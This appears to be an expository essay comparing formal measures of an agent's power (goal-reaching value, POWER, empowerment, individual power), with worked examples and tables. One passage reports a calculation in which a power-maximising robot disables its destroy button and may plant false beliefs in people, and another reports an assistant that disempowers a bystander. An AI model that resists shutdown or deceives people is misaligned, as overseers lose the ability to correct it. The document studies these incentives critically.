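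Information about a goal does not guarantee reaching it. Suppose someone swaps the wires of the two buttons in a lift, and passengers keep pressing the button for the floor they want. An observer who knows about the swap can still infer each passenger's goal equally well, but every passenger arrives at the wrong floor. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that any such relabelling leaves the information unchanged but can reduce every chance of success to 0. V_g avoids this problem only because it is calculated for an agent that uses the best policy, which here means pressing the button labelled for the other floor.

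### The radius of the reachable futures

Ji and colleagues describe empowerment geometrically. They use the version in which the agent chooses a whole policy and the deadline is random, so empowerment is at most log₂ K(s) whenever every state is holdable. Each policy gives a probability distribution over the agent's state at the deadline. We can picture these distributions as points in a region. If the region is large, the agent's choice of policy makes a big difference to its future.

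Empowerment is the *radius* of this region. Each possible central distribution has a Kullback–Leibler divergence to the reachable distribution furthest from it, and empowerment is the smallest such divergence over all centres. Any centre therefore gives an upper bound on empowerment. The proof of the earlier upper bound used the normalised best chances as the centre.

In the five-state world with γ = 0.9, the best centre gives a state d steps away a weight proportional to x^d, where x = γ(1 − γ)^((1 − γ)/γ) ≈ 0.697. Every direct route then has the same divergence from the centre, and no other policy has a larger one. Empowerment from the hall is log₂(1 + 3x + x²) = 1.84 bits, which is again the logarithm of the discounted count, with 0.697 in place of 0.9.

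| Start | K(s) | Upper bound, log₂ K(s) | Exact empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 4.51 | 2.17 | 1.84 |
| B | 4.42 | 2.14 | 1.75 |
| A | 4.249 | 2.09 | 1.59 |
| C | 4.168 | 2.06 | 1.52 |
| P | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The extra discount arises because the deadline can come before the agent reaches its goal. An observer who finds the agent still in the hall cannot tell whether it was staying there or had not yet left. The discount is largest for distant goals, because the agent can be interrupted at more places along the way. In this small world, the random deadline therefore restores K's ranking, which three-step empowerment loses.

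Ji and colleagues also interpret empowerment as time saved by committing to a plan. Suppose an agent repeatedly tries to finish in a particular state, always starting from the same place. It will need more attempts on average if it picks a new plan at random each time than if it sticks to a suitable plan. Empowerment is the average logarithm of the ratio of the first number of attempts to the second, with the plans and their probabilities chosen to maximize this average. In the one-step dry world, an agent in the hall that picks among its four actions at random needs four attempts on average to finish in A, while one that always walks to A needs one. The saving is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Time here means the number of fresh attempts, whereas in V_g(s) it means the number of steps.

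### What empowerment guarantees about rewards

Salge and colleagues had conjectured that seeking empowerment would help an agent with a wide range of later tasks. Ji and colleagues prove a limited version. They give each of the |S| states an independent reward from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance |S|. The agent learns the rewards and then picks whichever of its available plans gives the highest expected reward at the random deadline. If J(s) is the average of that highest expected reward, then

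J(s) ≥ I/(c√(2π)), with c ≈ 0.8,

where I is the mutual information between plan and final state, measured in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). An agent whose plans achieve the full empowerment of its state can therefore count on an average best reward of about 0.34 for each bit of empowerment. If its plans include the best policy for every reward function, J(s) is 1 − γ times the average optimal value for this distribution of rewards. So empowerment gives a lower bound on average optimal value, just as K gives an upper bound on empowerment.

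The proof compares one plan with the average of all plans. Being able to choose the better of the two once the rewards are known is worth half the expected gap between them. This gap is large when the plan's possible futures differ greatly from the average, as some plans' futures must if mutual information is high.

The bound can be loose. If an agent can choose between two final states with certainty, its empowerment is 1 bit and the theorem guarantees an average best reward of at least 0.34, but the true average is 0.80. In Ji and colleagues' tests, the bound became tighter as the agent's control over its final state grew, and looser as the number of possible final states grew.

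They also warn that a lower bound does not guarantee that states rank the same by empowerment as by reward. In their example, an agent can reach either of two final states with certainty from one starting state. From another, it can aim for any of three, but each action reaches its target with probability 23/30 and otherwise lands on one of the other two. The first start has more empowerment, at 1 bit against 0.57, but the second has the higher average best reward, at 0.95 against 0.80. Adding up the best chance of reaching each final state also gives the second start a higher total, at 2.3 against 2.

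Part of that result comes from the scale of the rewards. Ji and colleagues set the variance equal to the number of final states, which is 2 for the first start and 3 for the second. With a variance of 1 for both, the first start would have a slightly higher average reward (0.564 versus 0.550). Their warning still holds, because a small change to the example restores the conflict. If the three uncertain actions reach their targets 80% of the time, the second start has the higher average reward at equal variance (0.592), but its empowerment is only 0.66 bits.

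The guarantee also depends on treating all states alike. If rewards depend mainly on things the agent cannot affect, high empowerment may bring almost no reward. In continuous spaces, the guarantee can fail altogether.

### Doors, keys and central places

Ji and colleagues computed empowerment on small grids where the agent could move in four directions or stay put. On an open five-by-five grid, the central cell had the highest value. On eight-by-eight grids, they added a wall with a single opening. With γ = 0.5, empowerment was highest at the opening when it was in the middle of the wall, but highest in the middle of each half of the grid when the opening was in a corner. With γ = 0.95, it was highest at the opening in both cases. A far-sighted agent at the opening can quickly get to either side, and its choice of direction makes a large difference to where it ends up.

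In another grid, an agent could reach some cells only if it carried a key. The agent started at the bottom of a hallway, and the key lay at the top. Without any reward for picking up the key, an agent trained to seek states with high empowerment walked past the centre to fetch it, then carried it back to the centre. The state includes whether the agent has the key, so being at the centre with the key is a different state from being there without it, and gives access to more of the grid.

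These calculations were approximate even on such small grids, because |A| actions and |S| states can give as many as |A|^|S| policies. Instead of considering every policy, Ji and colleagues generated 500 or 1,000 random reward functions for each starting state, found the best policy for each reward function, and then looked for the mix of those policies that conveyed the most information. Computing K(s) requires only one best policy per goal and no search for the best mix.

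*On Preferred States of Agents* (Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) had already examined the preference for central places by comparing empowerment with *closeness centrality*, which is high when a point's average distance to all others in the network is short. The two were strongly correlated on a simple grid and on a scale-free network, in which a few points have very many connections. Short-horizon empowerment can be computed from information about the agent's surroundings alone, yet in many cases it predicted how central a point was in the whole network.

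K(s) is more directly related to closeness centrality. When γ is just below 1, K breaks ties by total distance, which gives the same ranking as closeness. Unlike K, closeness is hard to use when some states are unreachable, because the average distance is then infinite or undefined.

### Horizons and sequences

Turner and colleagues compare empowerment with POWER in an appendix and argue that POWER is better suited to Markov decision processes. One of their objections is that n-step empowerment requires an arbitrary horizon and ignores the agent's discount factor. The choice of horizon can greatly change the result. Suppose an agent starts in a lobby with three side rooms and must move at every step. After an odd number of steps it can be in any of the three rooms, so its empowerment is 1.58 bits, but after an even number it must be back in the lobby, so its empowerment is 0. Empowerment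 therefore has no limit as n grows.

The random deadline that Ji and colleagues use answers this objection because it averages over odd and even steps, and the discount factor γ sets the timescale. Someone still has to choose γ if the agent doesn't have one, but the same is true of POWER and K.

Turner and colleagues also object that empowerment doesn't measure control over the order of events. Suppose an agent walks through a red or a blue corridor and then settles in an east or a west room. In one building, the red corridor leads only to the east room and the blue corridor only to the west room. In another building, both corridors lead to both rooms. In both buildings, the agent has two possible locations after one step and two after two steps, so n-step empowerment is 1 bit. But in the second building the agent can choose its corridor and room independently, so it has four possible journeys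 instead of two.

A random deadline doesn't help here, because the observer still sees only one state. Turner and colleagues suggest measuring the information that the agent's choices carry to its whole trajectory. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' version does essentially that, and gives 1 bit for the first building and 2 for the second. POWER with independent uniform rewards also ranks the second building higher, since the agent can pick the better corridor and the better room separately. The discounted count is the same for both buildings, K = 1 + 2γ + 2γ², because a goal of reaching a single state can never require a particular route.

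Heitzig and Potham object more fundamentally that empowerment has no clear interpretation in terms of the ability to attain goals, which they regard as a key part of power. The action probabilities that achieve capacity are typically very random and would be useless for pursuing any goal, whereas each V_g(s) comes from a policy that an agent with goal g would want to follow. The upper and lower bounds partly supply this interpretation. But the two ring machines differ threefold in empowerment even though both give the same best chance of turning on any given light, so someone who wanted a particular light on would have no reason to prefer either machine.

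## Power as reliable attainment of goals

Goal-reaching value, POWER and empowerment all describe an agent that makes the best possible use of its situation, which people often fail to do. Suppose a safe has a thousand possible combinations, and someone who doesn't know the right one has time for a single try. As with the lottery ticket that Turner and colleagues discuss, some policy succeeds, so V_g for opening the safe is γ, or 0.9, although the person's real chance is one in a thousand. Writing the combination on the door would make success certain but leave V_g unchanged.

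Heitzig and Potham measure how many goals a person could attain, given how that person would actually behave. The first version appeared in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* as "informationally and cognitively constrained effective autonomous" (ICCEA) power. Their 2026 paper derives a similar formula from axioms and calls it *individual power*.

### What a person would attain by trying

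A goal in this theory is a set of states, such as all the states in which the safe is open. A model of the person's behaviour gives the probability of each action they would take in pursuit of each goal, allowing for mistakes, habits and what they expect others to do. The *capability* C_g(s) is then the discounted probability that the person attains goal g from state s:

- If g already holds in s, C_g(s) = 1.
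- If s is a final state in which g does not hold, C_g(s) = 0.
- Otherwise, C_g(s) = γ × E[C_g(s′)], where s′ is the next state if the person behaves as the model predicts.

The recursion for V_g differs only in using the best action instead of the predicted one. If every goal is a single state and the person always acts optimally, C_g(s) = V_g(s). Any other behaviour gives an equal or lower C_g(s).

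For example, suppose someone in the hall of the five-state world confuses the doors to A and B half the time. When heading for A, they walk into A or B with equal probability, and if they end up in B they come straight back to the hall. With γ = 0.9,

C_A(H) = 0.9 × (½ × 1 + ½ × 0.9 × C_A(H)),

which gives C_A(H) ≈ 0.756, compared with V_A(H) = 0.9. The person's capability is also 0.756 for B, and it is 0.681 for C instead of 0.81. If they make no other mistakes, their capabilities for the five single-state goals add up to 4.09, while K(H) is 4.51.

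The 2025 version gave a reward of 1 whenever the goal held, so it needed a rule that nobody could attain the same goal twice to keep values between 0 and 1. The 2026 recursion doesn't need this rule because it stops at the first attainment, as V_g does.

Heitzig and Potham give six axioms for capability. For instance, it must be 0 exactly when the person has no chance of attaining the goal, and it must rise when the prospects at the next step improve. The discounted probability satisfies these axioms, but so do formulas that transform the next step's capabilities before averaging them. Heitzig and Potham use the simplest formula that qualifies and call this a pragmatic choice.

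### Combining the goals

Individual power combines a person's capabilities into one number, measured in bits:

I(s) = log₂ Σ_g C_g(s)^ζ, with ζ greater than 1.

Someone who can attain any one of k goals with certainty, and without delay, has log₂ k bits. The formula follows from these axioms, each of which narrows down the possibilities:

1. Goal labels do not matter, so only the capabilities count. Power must also rise smoothly with each capability, and a goal that is equally attainable in two situations must not affect which ranks higher. Power then has to depend on a sum Σ_g f(C_g) for some increasing function f.
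2. Unreachable goals add nothing, so f(0) = 0.
3. Reliability is preferable. Shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must increase power, so f must curve upwards.
4. Equal delay changes no ranking. If every capability shrinks by the same factor, the order of situations stays the same. This forces f to be a power of the capability, x^ζ up to a constant, and the upward curve requires ζ > 1.
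5. Independent situations add up. Someone who can choose any of 4 films and, separately, any of 8 meals has 32 combinations, and 2 + 3 = 5 bits. Only a logarithm turns multiplication into addition in this way.

The last step relies on capabilities multiplying when a person pursues two unrelated goals together. This is exact for plain probabilities, but not with discounting. With a discount factor of 0.9, two goals that are each one step away each have a capability of 0.9. Attaining both also takes one step, so the pair has a capability of 0.9 rather than 0.81. This flaw affects the scale on which we measure power, but not how one person's situations rank, because taking a logarithm preserves the order.

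At ζ = 1, with optimal behaviour and single-state goals, the formula becomes log₂ K(s), so it ranks situations exactly as averaged goal-reaching value does. The plain average is the boundary case that the reliability axiom excludes. For example, capabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have the same sum as capabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, but the axiom requires the second pair to give more power. The sums of their squares, 0.52 and 0.68, meet this requirement. A weaker axiom, requiring only that such a shift never *reduce* power, would allow ζ = 1. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do allow it, and use it in their simulations.

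When moves are certain and the person acts optimally, ζ has the same effect as changing the discount factor from γ to γ^ζ. A goal d steps away contributes (γ^d)^ζ = (γ^ζ)^d, and individual power is the logarithm of the resulting discounted count. With γ = 0.9 and ζ = 2, the discount factor becomes 0.81, and the count from the hall is 4.09, or 2.03 bits. The person who confuses the doors has 1.77 bits. Because capability depends on both probability and delay, a higher ζ favours nearby goals as well as reliable ones.

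Heitzig and Potham argue for ζ = 2 from symmetry. Suppose there are eight possible outcomes, each of them a goal. A person who can choose freely among them has 3 bits of power. If the same outcome occurs whatever the person does, they have 0 bits. If a fair lottery picks the outcome, each capability is 1/8 and the formula gives 3(1 − ζ) bits. Heitzig and Potham regard the lottery as the reverse of free choice, since chance decides everything, so they want it to score −3 bits, which requires ζ = 2. This argument appeals only to someone who already thinks that a person has less power under a lottery than under a fixed outcome, and that this difference is exactly as large as the difference between a fixed outcome and free choice.

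### When a longer menu gives less power

Suppose a person wants one of k options and chooses the intended one with probability

p = e^β/(e^β + k − 1).

The parameter β measures how accurately they choose. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they make fewer mistakes. Each option is a separate goal, so, ignoring delay, individual power is log₂(k × p^ζ). A longer menu offers more goals but makes each one less reliable. The two effects balance when

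k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1).

For β = 3 and ζ = 2, this gives about 19 options.

| Options | Chance of getting the intended one | Individual power, ζ = 2 | Individual power, ζ = 1 | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.86 bits | 0.93 bits | 1 bit |
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 | 2.06 | 2.32 |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 | 3.32 | 4.25 |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 | 4.08 | 6.64 |
| 1,000 | 2% | −1.36 | 4.30 | 9.97 |

At ζ = 1, power never falls as the menu grows. It levels off just below 4.33 bits, because k × p approaches e^β, about 20. Empowerment grows without limit, since it depends only on what the buttons do and assumes someone can press them accurately. POWER with independent uniform rewards also rises with every option, for the same reason. The variant of POWER that Turner and colleagues base on the best policy an agent knows is closer to capability.

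With the ideal menu of 19 options, the person gets something they did not want almost half the time. Raising ζ to 3 cuts the ideal menu to about 10 options and raises the success rate to 69%, so choosing ζ partly means deciding how many mistakes are acceptable. The ideal length is also very sensitive to β, rising from about 6 options at β = 2 to 54 at β = 4. The formula assumes that every extra option is equally distracting, however the menu is arranged, but someone looking for a name in an alphabetical list of a thousand will usually find it.

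Mistakes also make it worthwhile to check what a person wants. In another of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person orders a robot to do A or B, but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The robot can obey immediately or ask for confirmation, starting again if the answers disagree. With γ = 0.99 for each answer, the person's capability for either goal is 0.891 if the robot obeys immediately, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation and 0.958 if it asks for two. For someone who never made mistakes, the values would be 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97. A robot that maximised the person's goal-reaching value would therefore never ask.

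In 2025, Heitzig and Potham tested their approach in a small grid where a locked door blocked a person's way. The robot's only objective was to increase the person's long-term power, with every open cell treated as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce useful help even when the robot has no information about what the person wants. The test leaves open whether modelling mistakes made a difference, since opening the door and clearing the path would also raise the person's K.

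### Scrambled controls

The difference between actual and optimal ability is greatest when someone rearranges familiar controls. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example with two goals and a button for each. Pressing a button attains its goal 90% of the time. Otherwise it fails in a way that looks the same for both buttons, so the outcome provides 0.9 bits of information about the goal on average.

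Suppose someone swaps the wires and the person keeps pressing the same button for each goal. As with the swapped lift buttons, the information stays at 0.9 bits, but the person's success rate falls from 90% to 0%. With ζ = 2 and no discounting, individual power falls from 0.70 bits to minus infinity because every capability is zero. With more than two goals, every goal whose result has moved becomes unattainable if pursuing one goal never attained another by accident before the change. An assistant rewarded for this kind of information would receive the same reward whether the controls worked or were scrambled.

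Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, had already noticed that shuffling the keys of a keyboard does not change how much information passes from a typist's key presses to the screen. They proposed also measuring the information that passes from the screen to the key presses, assuming that people respond less consistently when controls are confusing. They tested the combined score on 540,000 examples of people typing, playing games and controlling simulated robots with keyboards or eye movements. Interfaces with higher scores tended to give better results, with an average rank correlation of 0.43. So a measure of information can partly detect bad controls if confusion makes people erratic, but it fails completely in the swapped-button example because the person there is perfectly consistent.

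The swap lowers capability even if the behaviour model does not assume that people become erratic, but the size of the drop depends on what the model predicts about learning. Suppose the buttons always work, a wrong result does no lasting harm, and the person tries the other button after one mistake. With γ = 0.9 for each press, their capability falls only from 0.9 to 0.81. Averaged goal-reaching value does not change, because an optimal agent would press the other button and V_g would still be 0.9 for both goals. POWER and empowerment are unchanged for the same reason, so only a measure based on modelled behaviour can detect the swap.

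Which kind of ability matters depends on how long the person has to learn. For someone buying a piano, what a skilled player could do with it may matter more than what the buyer can play today. When someone reaches for an emergency brake, only what they will actually do matters.

### The cost of modelling behaviour

A measure of actual ability depends on an accurate model of behaviour. Heitzig and Potham warn that errors in training the model could lead to "wishful thinking", in which a robot overestimates what people can do. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that their guarantees apply to a real person only as far as the model of that person is accurate. V_g avoids this problem because it requires a model of the surroundings but not of how the person makes decisions.

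A measure based on modelled behaviour can also treat restraint as inability. Suppose a nurse could open an unlocked medicine cabinet but would never do so without permission. The nurse's goal-reaching value for an open cabinet is 0.9. Heitzig and Potham's behaviour model includes social norms, so if it predicts that the nurse would never break this norm, the capability is 0. On the dispositional view of power, the nurse has the ability and chooses not to use it.

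The 2025 version assumed that people expect the robot to respond in the worst way it has not ruled out. Heitzig and Potham made this assumption "not for realism" but to give the robot a reason to make binding promises about how it would respond. People who can rely on such promises can plan better, which increases their capability. But the more a behaviour model is designed to influence the robot, the less we can treat its output as a measurement of what people can do.

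The theory also requires several value judgements. Measuring one person's power requires a discount factor γ and an exponent ζ. Using this measure as a robot's objective requires five more parameters, which govern inequality between people, the weight of the future, unevenness over time, uncertainty and how strongly the robot maximises the result. The axioms restrict the parameters' ranges but do not determine their values.

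Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the objective could create undesirable incentives. A robot might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them attain their goals, for example by making them cooperate. It might also gain more power than the people it helps if it made discoveries that only it could use. In one calculation, a person has 100 bits of power while the robot is running and 90 while it is paused or destroyed. The robot leaves its pause button working only if it expects the person to press it in fewer than about one step in eleven. It disables its destroy button unless it thinks the person is very unlikely to use it. Heitzig and Potham are not sure that such behaviour is undesirable, since by their measure it increases human power. That defence assumes that the measure is right, and a person who wants to press the button might disagree.

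Helping one person can harm another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) tested assistants that served one user while a bystander was present. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite its finding that maximising the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in 27–56% of the randomly generated environments. The rate was 27% when the assistant could also freeze the bystander in place. The experimenters explain that the assistant calculated the user's empowerment as if the bystander moved at random, so it had already allowed for the bystander's movements and had no reason to stop them.

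These experiments used empowerment, not individual power, and Heitzig and Potham's full objective gives weight to everyone affected. If two people each have a choice between two options and the objective's inequality parameter is set to 1, no gain to one person can compensate for taking away the other's choice. But Heitzig and Potham leave the study of how people affect one another's capabilities to future work.

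## When outcomes are uncertain

In the dry five-state world, K, POWER, empowerment and individual power all rank the hall first or joint first, and the pit last, largely because the agent in this world can choose exactly what happens. The rankings differ more when outside events move the agent or its actions don't have their intended effect.

### A passenger who cannot get off

Suppose a passenger is on a circular train that passes ten stations, one per step, and never opens its doors. The passenger has no choices, yet will visit every station. With γ = 0.9,

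K(s) = 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁹ = 6.51,

and as γ approaches 1, K(s) approaches 10. Someone who could travel freely between the stations and stay at any of them would have the same limit. V_g(s) is the best result that any policy can achieve, and it stays the same whether the other policies do worse or just as well.

If the passenger instead receives a reward for every step spent at the goal, it is rewarded only once every ten steps. U_g(g) is then 1/(1 − γ¹⁰) = 1.54, compared with 10 for a state where an agent can stay. The sum of U_g(s) over all goals is 6.51 × 1.54 = 10, and multiplying by 1 − γ gives 1. This total must be 1 at every γ for any agent with only one possible policy.

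The table compares the sealed train with a train that lets the passenger get off and wait at any station, and with a dead end in a world of ten states. In the table, empowerment means the random-deadline version.

| With γ = 0.9 | Sealed train | Train with doors | Dead end |
|---|---|---|---|
| K(s) | 6.51 | 6.51 | 1 |
| (1 − γ) × sum of U_g(s) | 1 | 6.51 | 1 |
| POWER, indicator rewards | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
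| Empowerment | 0 bits | 1.68 bits | 0 bits |
| Individual power, ζ = 2 | 2.21 bits | 2.21 bits | 0 bits |

Opening the doors gives the passenger a real choice but leaves K unchanged. Individual power has the same fault, because capability also stops when a goal is first attained.

*Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) discusses a distinction that the political theorist Brian Barry drew between *luck*, the probability of getting what you want without trying, and *decisiveness*, the increase in that probability if you try. V_g(s) includes both. Ignoring delay, the passenger has a luck of 1 and a decisiveness of 0 for every station.

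We could try to remove luck by subtracting what the agent would get under some default policy. With a reward paid once, the total that remains depends on which default we choose. With a reward paid at every step, it doesn't. The shares of discounted time that any default policy spends in the various states add up to 1, so subtracting them always leaves

(1 − γ) × Σ_g U_g(s) − 1.

This is 0 for the passenger and 3.51 for an agent in the hall. It is 0 only when every policy divides the agent's time between states in the same way, and random-deadline empowerment is also 0 only in that case. So the count that gives reward once per goal measures reachability, while the version that gives reward at every step comes closer to measuring control.

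Work by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggests two other ways to deal with the train. They define a *first-outcome goal*, which a person attains only by reaching it before any other goal. The passenger can then attain only the next station, and without discounting has 0 bits of individual power. But someone walking from the hall to C would fail to attain it because they pass through B first. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also say they use this definition only as a device for analysis. Their lower bound for overlapping goals handles the train more naturally. If the ride lasts long enough to pass every station, the passenger is as sure to attain a random goal as the one they are pursuing, so the bound is 0.

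Lukes and Haglund themselves distrust the distinction between power and luck. They criticise Keith Dowding, who describes capitalists as "systematically lucky" because society is arranged so that they get what they want without having to act. Lukes and Haglund reply that a government's electoral prospects depend heavily on how capitalists behave, so capitalists constrain politicians just by doing business. A Markov decision process can fail to capture this kind of power. Firms seem to have no influence over the government's friendliness to business if the modeller treats it as a fixed feature of the world, but they have a lot if the model lets the government react when firms move their money elsewhere. The accuracy of a score of 0 for control therefore depends on how well the model represents other people's responses.

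### Options that do not always work

An agent can also have real choices whose results it cannot rely on. A person might face four drinks machines, each of which they can use once. The first has one button for tea and one for coffee, and each always gives its drink. The second has one button that gives tea or coffee at random and another that gives juice or milk at random. The third has three buttons for three drinks. Each gives the right drink 70% of the time and otherwise gives one of the other two with equal probability. The fourth has a single button that gives one of k drinks at random.

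The best chance of getting each drink is the highest probability that any button offers. The sum of these best chances is the one-step version of K, leaving out delay and the starting state. The last column gives POWER when the person's rewards for the drinks are independent and uniform between 0 and 1 and the drink they get is final.

| Machine | Sum of best chances | Empowerment | Individual power, ζ = 2 | POWER, uniform rewards |
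|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sure drinks | 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.667 |
| Two coin tosses over four drinks | 2 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0.617 |
| Three aims, each 70% reliable | 2.1 | 0.40 bits | 0.56 bits | 0.638 |
| One button, k equally likely drinks | 1 | 0 bits | −log₂ k bits | 0.500 |

The sum of best chances ranks the three unreliable aims first. Empowerment ranks them third, with the sure drinks and the coin tosses tied for first. Individual power and POWER with uniform rewards both rank the sure drinks first, the unreliable aims second and the coin tosses third.

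Empowerment is the same for the coin tosses as for the sure drinks because it measures only how well the outcome identifies the action. Jung and colleagues note that empowerment is highest when no two actions can produce the same outcome. The coin-toss machine meets this condition, since anyone who sees a cup of tea knows which button the person pressed, but the person couldn't choose tea over coffee. On the third machine, any button can produce any drink, so the drink is weaker evidence of which button the person pressed, even though they usually get the drink they want.

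Individual power penalises the coin tosses because squaring turns four chances of 1/2 into four contributions of 1/4. Heitzig and Potham connect this to empowerment. For a person who always picks the best action for their goal, they prove that individual power at ζ = 2 is at least

information from action to outcome − uncertainty about the outcome given the action,

with the action probabilities chosen to make this difference as large as possible. For the two sure drinks this is 1 − 0 = 1 bit, for the coin tosses 1 − 1 = 0 bits, and for the single button 0 − log₂ k bits. In all three cases it equals individual power exactly. For the unreliable aims it is only 0.40 − 1.18 = −0.78 bits, well below the true 0.56.

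Heitzig and Potham intend a choice between two certain outcomes to give more power than a choice between two coin tosses. But the coin-toss machine scores 0 bits, the same as a machine whose only button always gives tea. If each of the two buttons instead picked at random among three drinks that the other button never gives, the score would be log₂(6/9) = −0.58 bits. By this measure, a person who can choose between two lotteries would then have less power than a person with no choice.

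The coin tosses also do worse under POWER with uniform rewards. Each button gives the average of two rewards, and averages vary less than single rewards, so the better of two coin tosses is usually worth less than the better of two sure drinks. With indicator rewards, POWER is proportional to the sum of best chances, so the sure drinks and the coin tosses tie again.

### Half a chance as half an option

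Voting theory supports the plain sum. *Power and freedom in mechanisms* (Basteck and Lojkine, 2025) defines an agent's menu as the set of outcomes that could result as the agent's reported preferences vary while everyone else's stay fixed. In a vote between Yes and No, a voter who can decide the result has the menu {Yes, No}, while any other voter's menu contains only one outcome. If a voter is decisive with probability p, the expected size of the menu is 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p.

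In a committee of three where the other two members vote by tossing coins, the third is decisive half the time, so the expected menu size is 1.5. The third member's best chance of a Yes is 3/4, since at least one of the others votes Yes with that probability. The best chance of a No is also 3/4, so the two add up to 1.5 as well. The two figures are equal even if the coins are biased, because the best chances always add up to 1 plus the difference that the member's vote makes to the probability of a Yes, and that difference is the chance of being decisive. With fair coins, the member gets their way 75% of the time but is decisive only 50% of the time, because both colleagues agree with them the other 25%. Basteck and Lojkine make the same point about a vote in which everyone wants the same result and gets it, though no single voter could have changed it.

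The sum of best chances also equals the expected menu size in some choices with more than two outcomes. Suppose a person is second in a queue for three houses and must submit a ranking without knowing which house the first person, who picks at random, will take. Two houses will be left, so the menu always has two options. Ranking a particular house first secures it whenever it is still available, which happens with probability 2/3, so the best chances for the three houses sum to 3 × 2/3 = 2. This works because the procedure is *strategy-proof*, meaning nobody can do better by misreporting their preferences.

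Before learning which house has gone, the person in the queue has 0.67 bits of empowerment and 0.42 bits of individual power at ζ = 2. Both rise to 1 bit once they learn this. The plain count is 2 throughout.

Unreliable options are much more useful when a person can try again, so a preference for reliability matters most when a mistake is final. Suppose a person can keep pressing buttons until the right drink arrives, and each press takes one step with γ = 0.9. On the coin-toss machine, the value of seeking any particular drink satisfies V = 0.9 × (½ + ½V), so V ≈ 0.82. On the machine with two sure drinks, the value is 0.9. Individual power at ζ = 2 is now log₂(4 × 0.82²) ≈ 1.42 bits for the coin-toss machine and log₂(2 × 0.9²) ≈ 0.70 bits for the reliable one, which reverses the earlier ranking.

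### Taking a chance on a better position

Chance can also affect which position an agent ends up in. Suppose an agent can choose between a position from which it can reach 3 states and a fair coin toss that puts it in a position from which it can reach either 1 or 6. The agent is far-sighted, can stay in any state it reaches, and sees how the coin lands before choosing where to go. The last column of the table shows how many reachable states a guaranteed position would need to be worth as much as the coin toss.

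| Measure | Sure position | Coin toss | States that would match the coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of reachable states | 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Logarithm of that number | 1.58 bits | 1.29 bits | 2.45 |
| POWER, uniform rewards | 0.75 | 0.68 | 2.11 |
| Heitzig and Potham's long-term objective | 1.58 bits | 0.78 bits | 1.71 |

Only the plain count favours the coin toss. Turner and colleagues judge actions by expected POWER, so the coin toss scores the average of 1/2 and 6/7, which is less than the 3/4 for 3 states. Going from 3 states to 6 adds 0.11 to POWER, while going from 3 to 1 subtracts 0.25. POWER with indicator rewards would favour the coin toss too, so the disagreement is about what the agent is likely to want.

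Suppose that the ten states in the three positions are all different and that the agent knows its goal before deciding whether to toss. If its goal is to reach one of the ten, each equally likely, it prefers the coin toss for 7 goals and the sure position for 3. If it instead has independent uniform rewards for all ten, the coin toss is better only about 36% of the time, when the average of its one reward on the bad side and its best reward on the good side exceeds the best of the three sure rewards. Similarly, a collector who needs one particular stamp should gamble more often than a tourist who would enjoy most places.

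Heitzig and Potham's objective is more cautious than the logarithm because they chose to have the AI system avoid uncertainty about future human power. Their axioms would also allow the system to be neutral towards this uncertainty or seek it, but they want the system to reduce it. The table's figure is for one person at a single moment, with all three of the objective's aversion parameters set to 1. The objective then averages the reciprocals of the two counts, 1 and 1/6, so the bad result makes up most of the average. Higher values of the uncertainty parameter would bring the value of the coin toss closer to that of its bad result.

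All these figures depend on the agent seeing the coin before it acts. Salge and colleagues report Philippe Capdepuy's result that an agent's average empowerment when it knows its situation is at least as high as its empowerment when it doesn't. For example, a lift with two buttons may be wired straight or crossed, with equal probability. A passenger who knows the wiring has 1 bit of empowerment whichever way it is wired, and can certainly reach either floor. A passenger who doesn't know has 0 bits and at best a 1/2 chance of reaching each floor, so the sum of best chances falls from 2 to 1. Information about the situation can therefore increase power even if nothing else changes.

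### How often the measures agree

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues tested how often the measures disagree outside examples built to separate them, using 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person had 8 actions and there were 5 possible outcomes, each of them a goal. For each action, the computer drew the outcome probabilities at random, with every possible distribution equally likely. The person chose once, taking the action most likely to attain their goal.

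In the experiment, empowerment averaged 0.585 bits. *Goal revelation*, the information that the outcome gives about which goal the person was pursuing, averaged 0.497 bits. The lower bound on goal revelation implied by individual power averaged 0.274 bits.

Individual power averaged 1.228 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues calculated it with ζ = 1 and no discounting, so it is the logarithm of the sum of best chances. The guaranteed minimum rises whenever individual power does, so it ranks states exactly as averaged goal-reaching value over the five outcomes would. The guaranteed minimum's agreement with empowerment therefore shows how closely K and empowerment agree in these worlds.

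The rank correlation in the table is Kendall's τ, the share of state pairs that two scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

| Scores compared | Rank correlation | Pairs in the same order | Same best state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and goal revelation | 0.751 | 88% | 57.8% |
| Goal revelation and guaranteed minimum | 0.619 | 81% | 41.8% |
| Empowerment and guaranteed minimum | 0.581 | 79% | – |

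Averaged goal-reaching value and empowerment ordered about four in five pairs of states the same way. Two random picks from 50 states would match only 2% of the time, far less often than the coin flip to which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare the agreement on the best state. When the scores chose different states, the difference was usually small. The state with the highest guaranteed minimum was on average at the 96th percentile for goal revelation, and it was in the top tenth in 88% of environments. The state with the highest goal revelation was on average at the 98th percentile for empowerment.

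Further runs, with 300 environments for each setting, suggest that randomness is one source of the disagreement. The correlation between goal revelation and the guaranteed minimum rose to 0.715 when each action tended to have one likely outcome, and fell to 0.569 when the outcomes were more evenly spread. The correlation was also lower in larger environments, at 0.556 with 8 outcomes and 12 actions compared with 0.693 with 3 outcomes and 4 actions, so agreement in small environments may overstate agreement in large ones.

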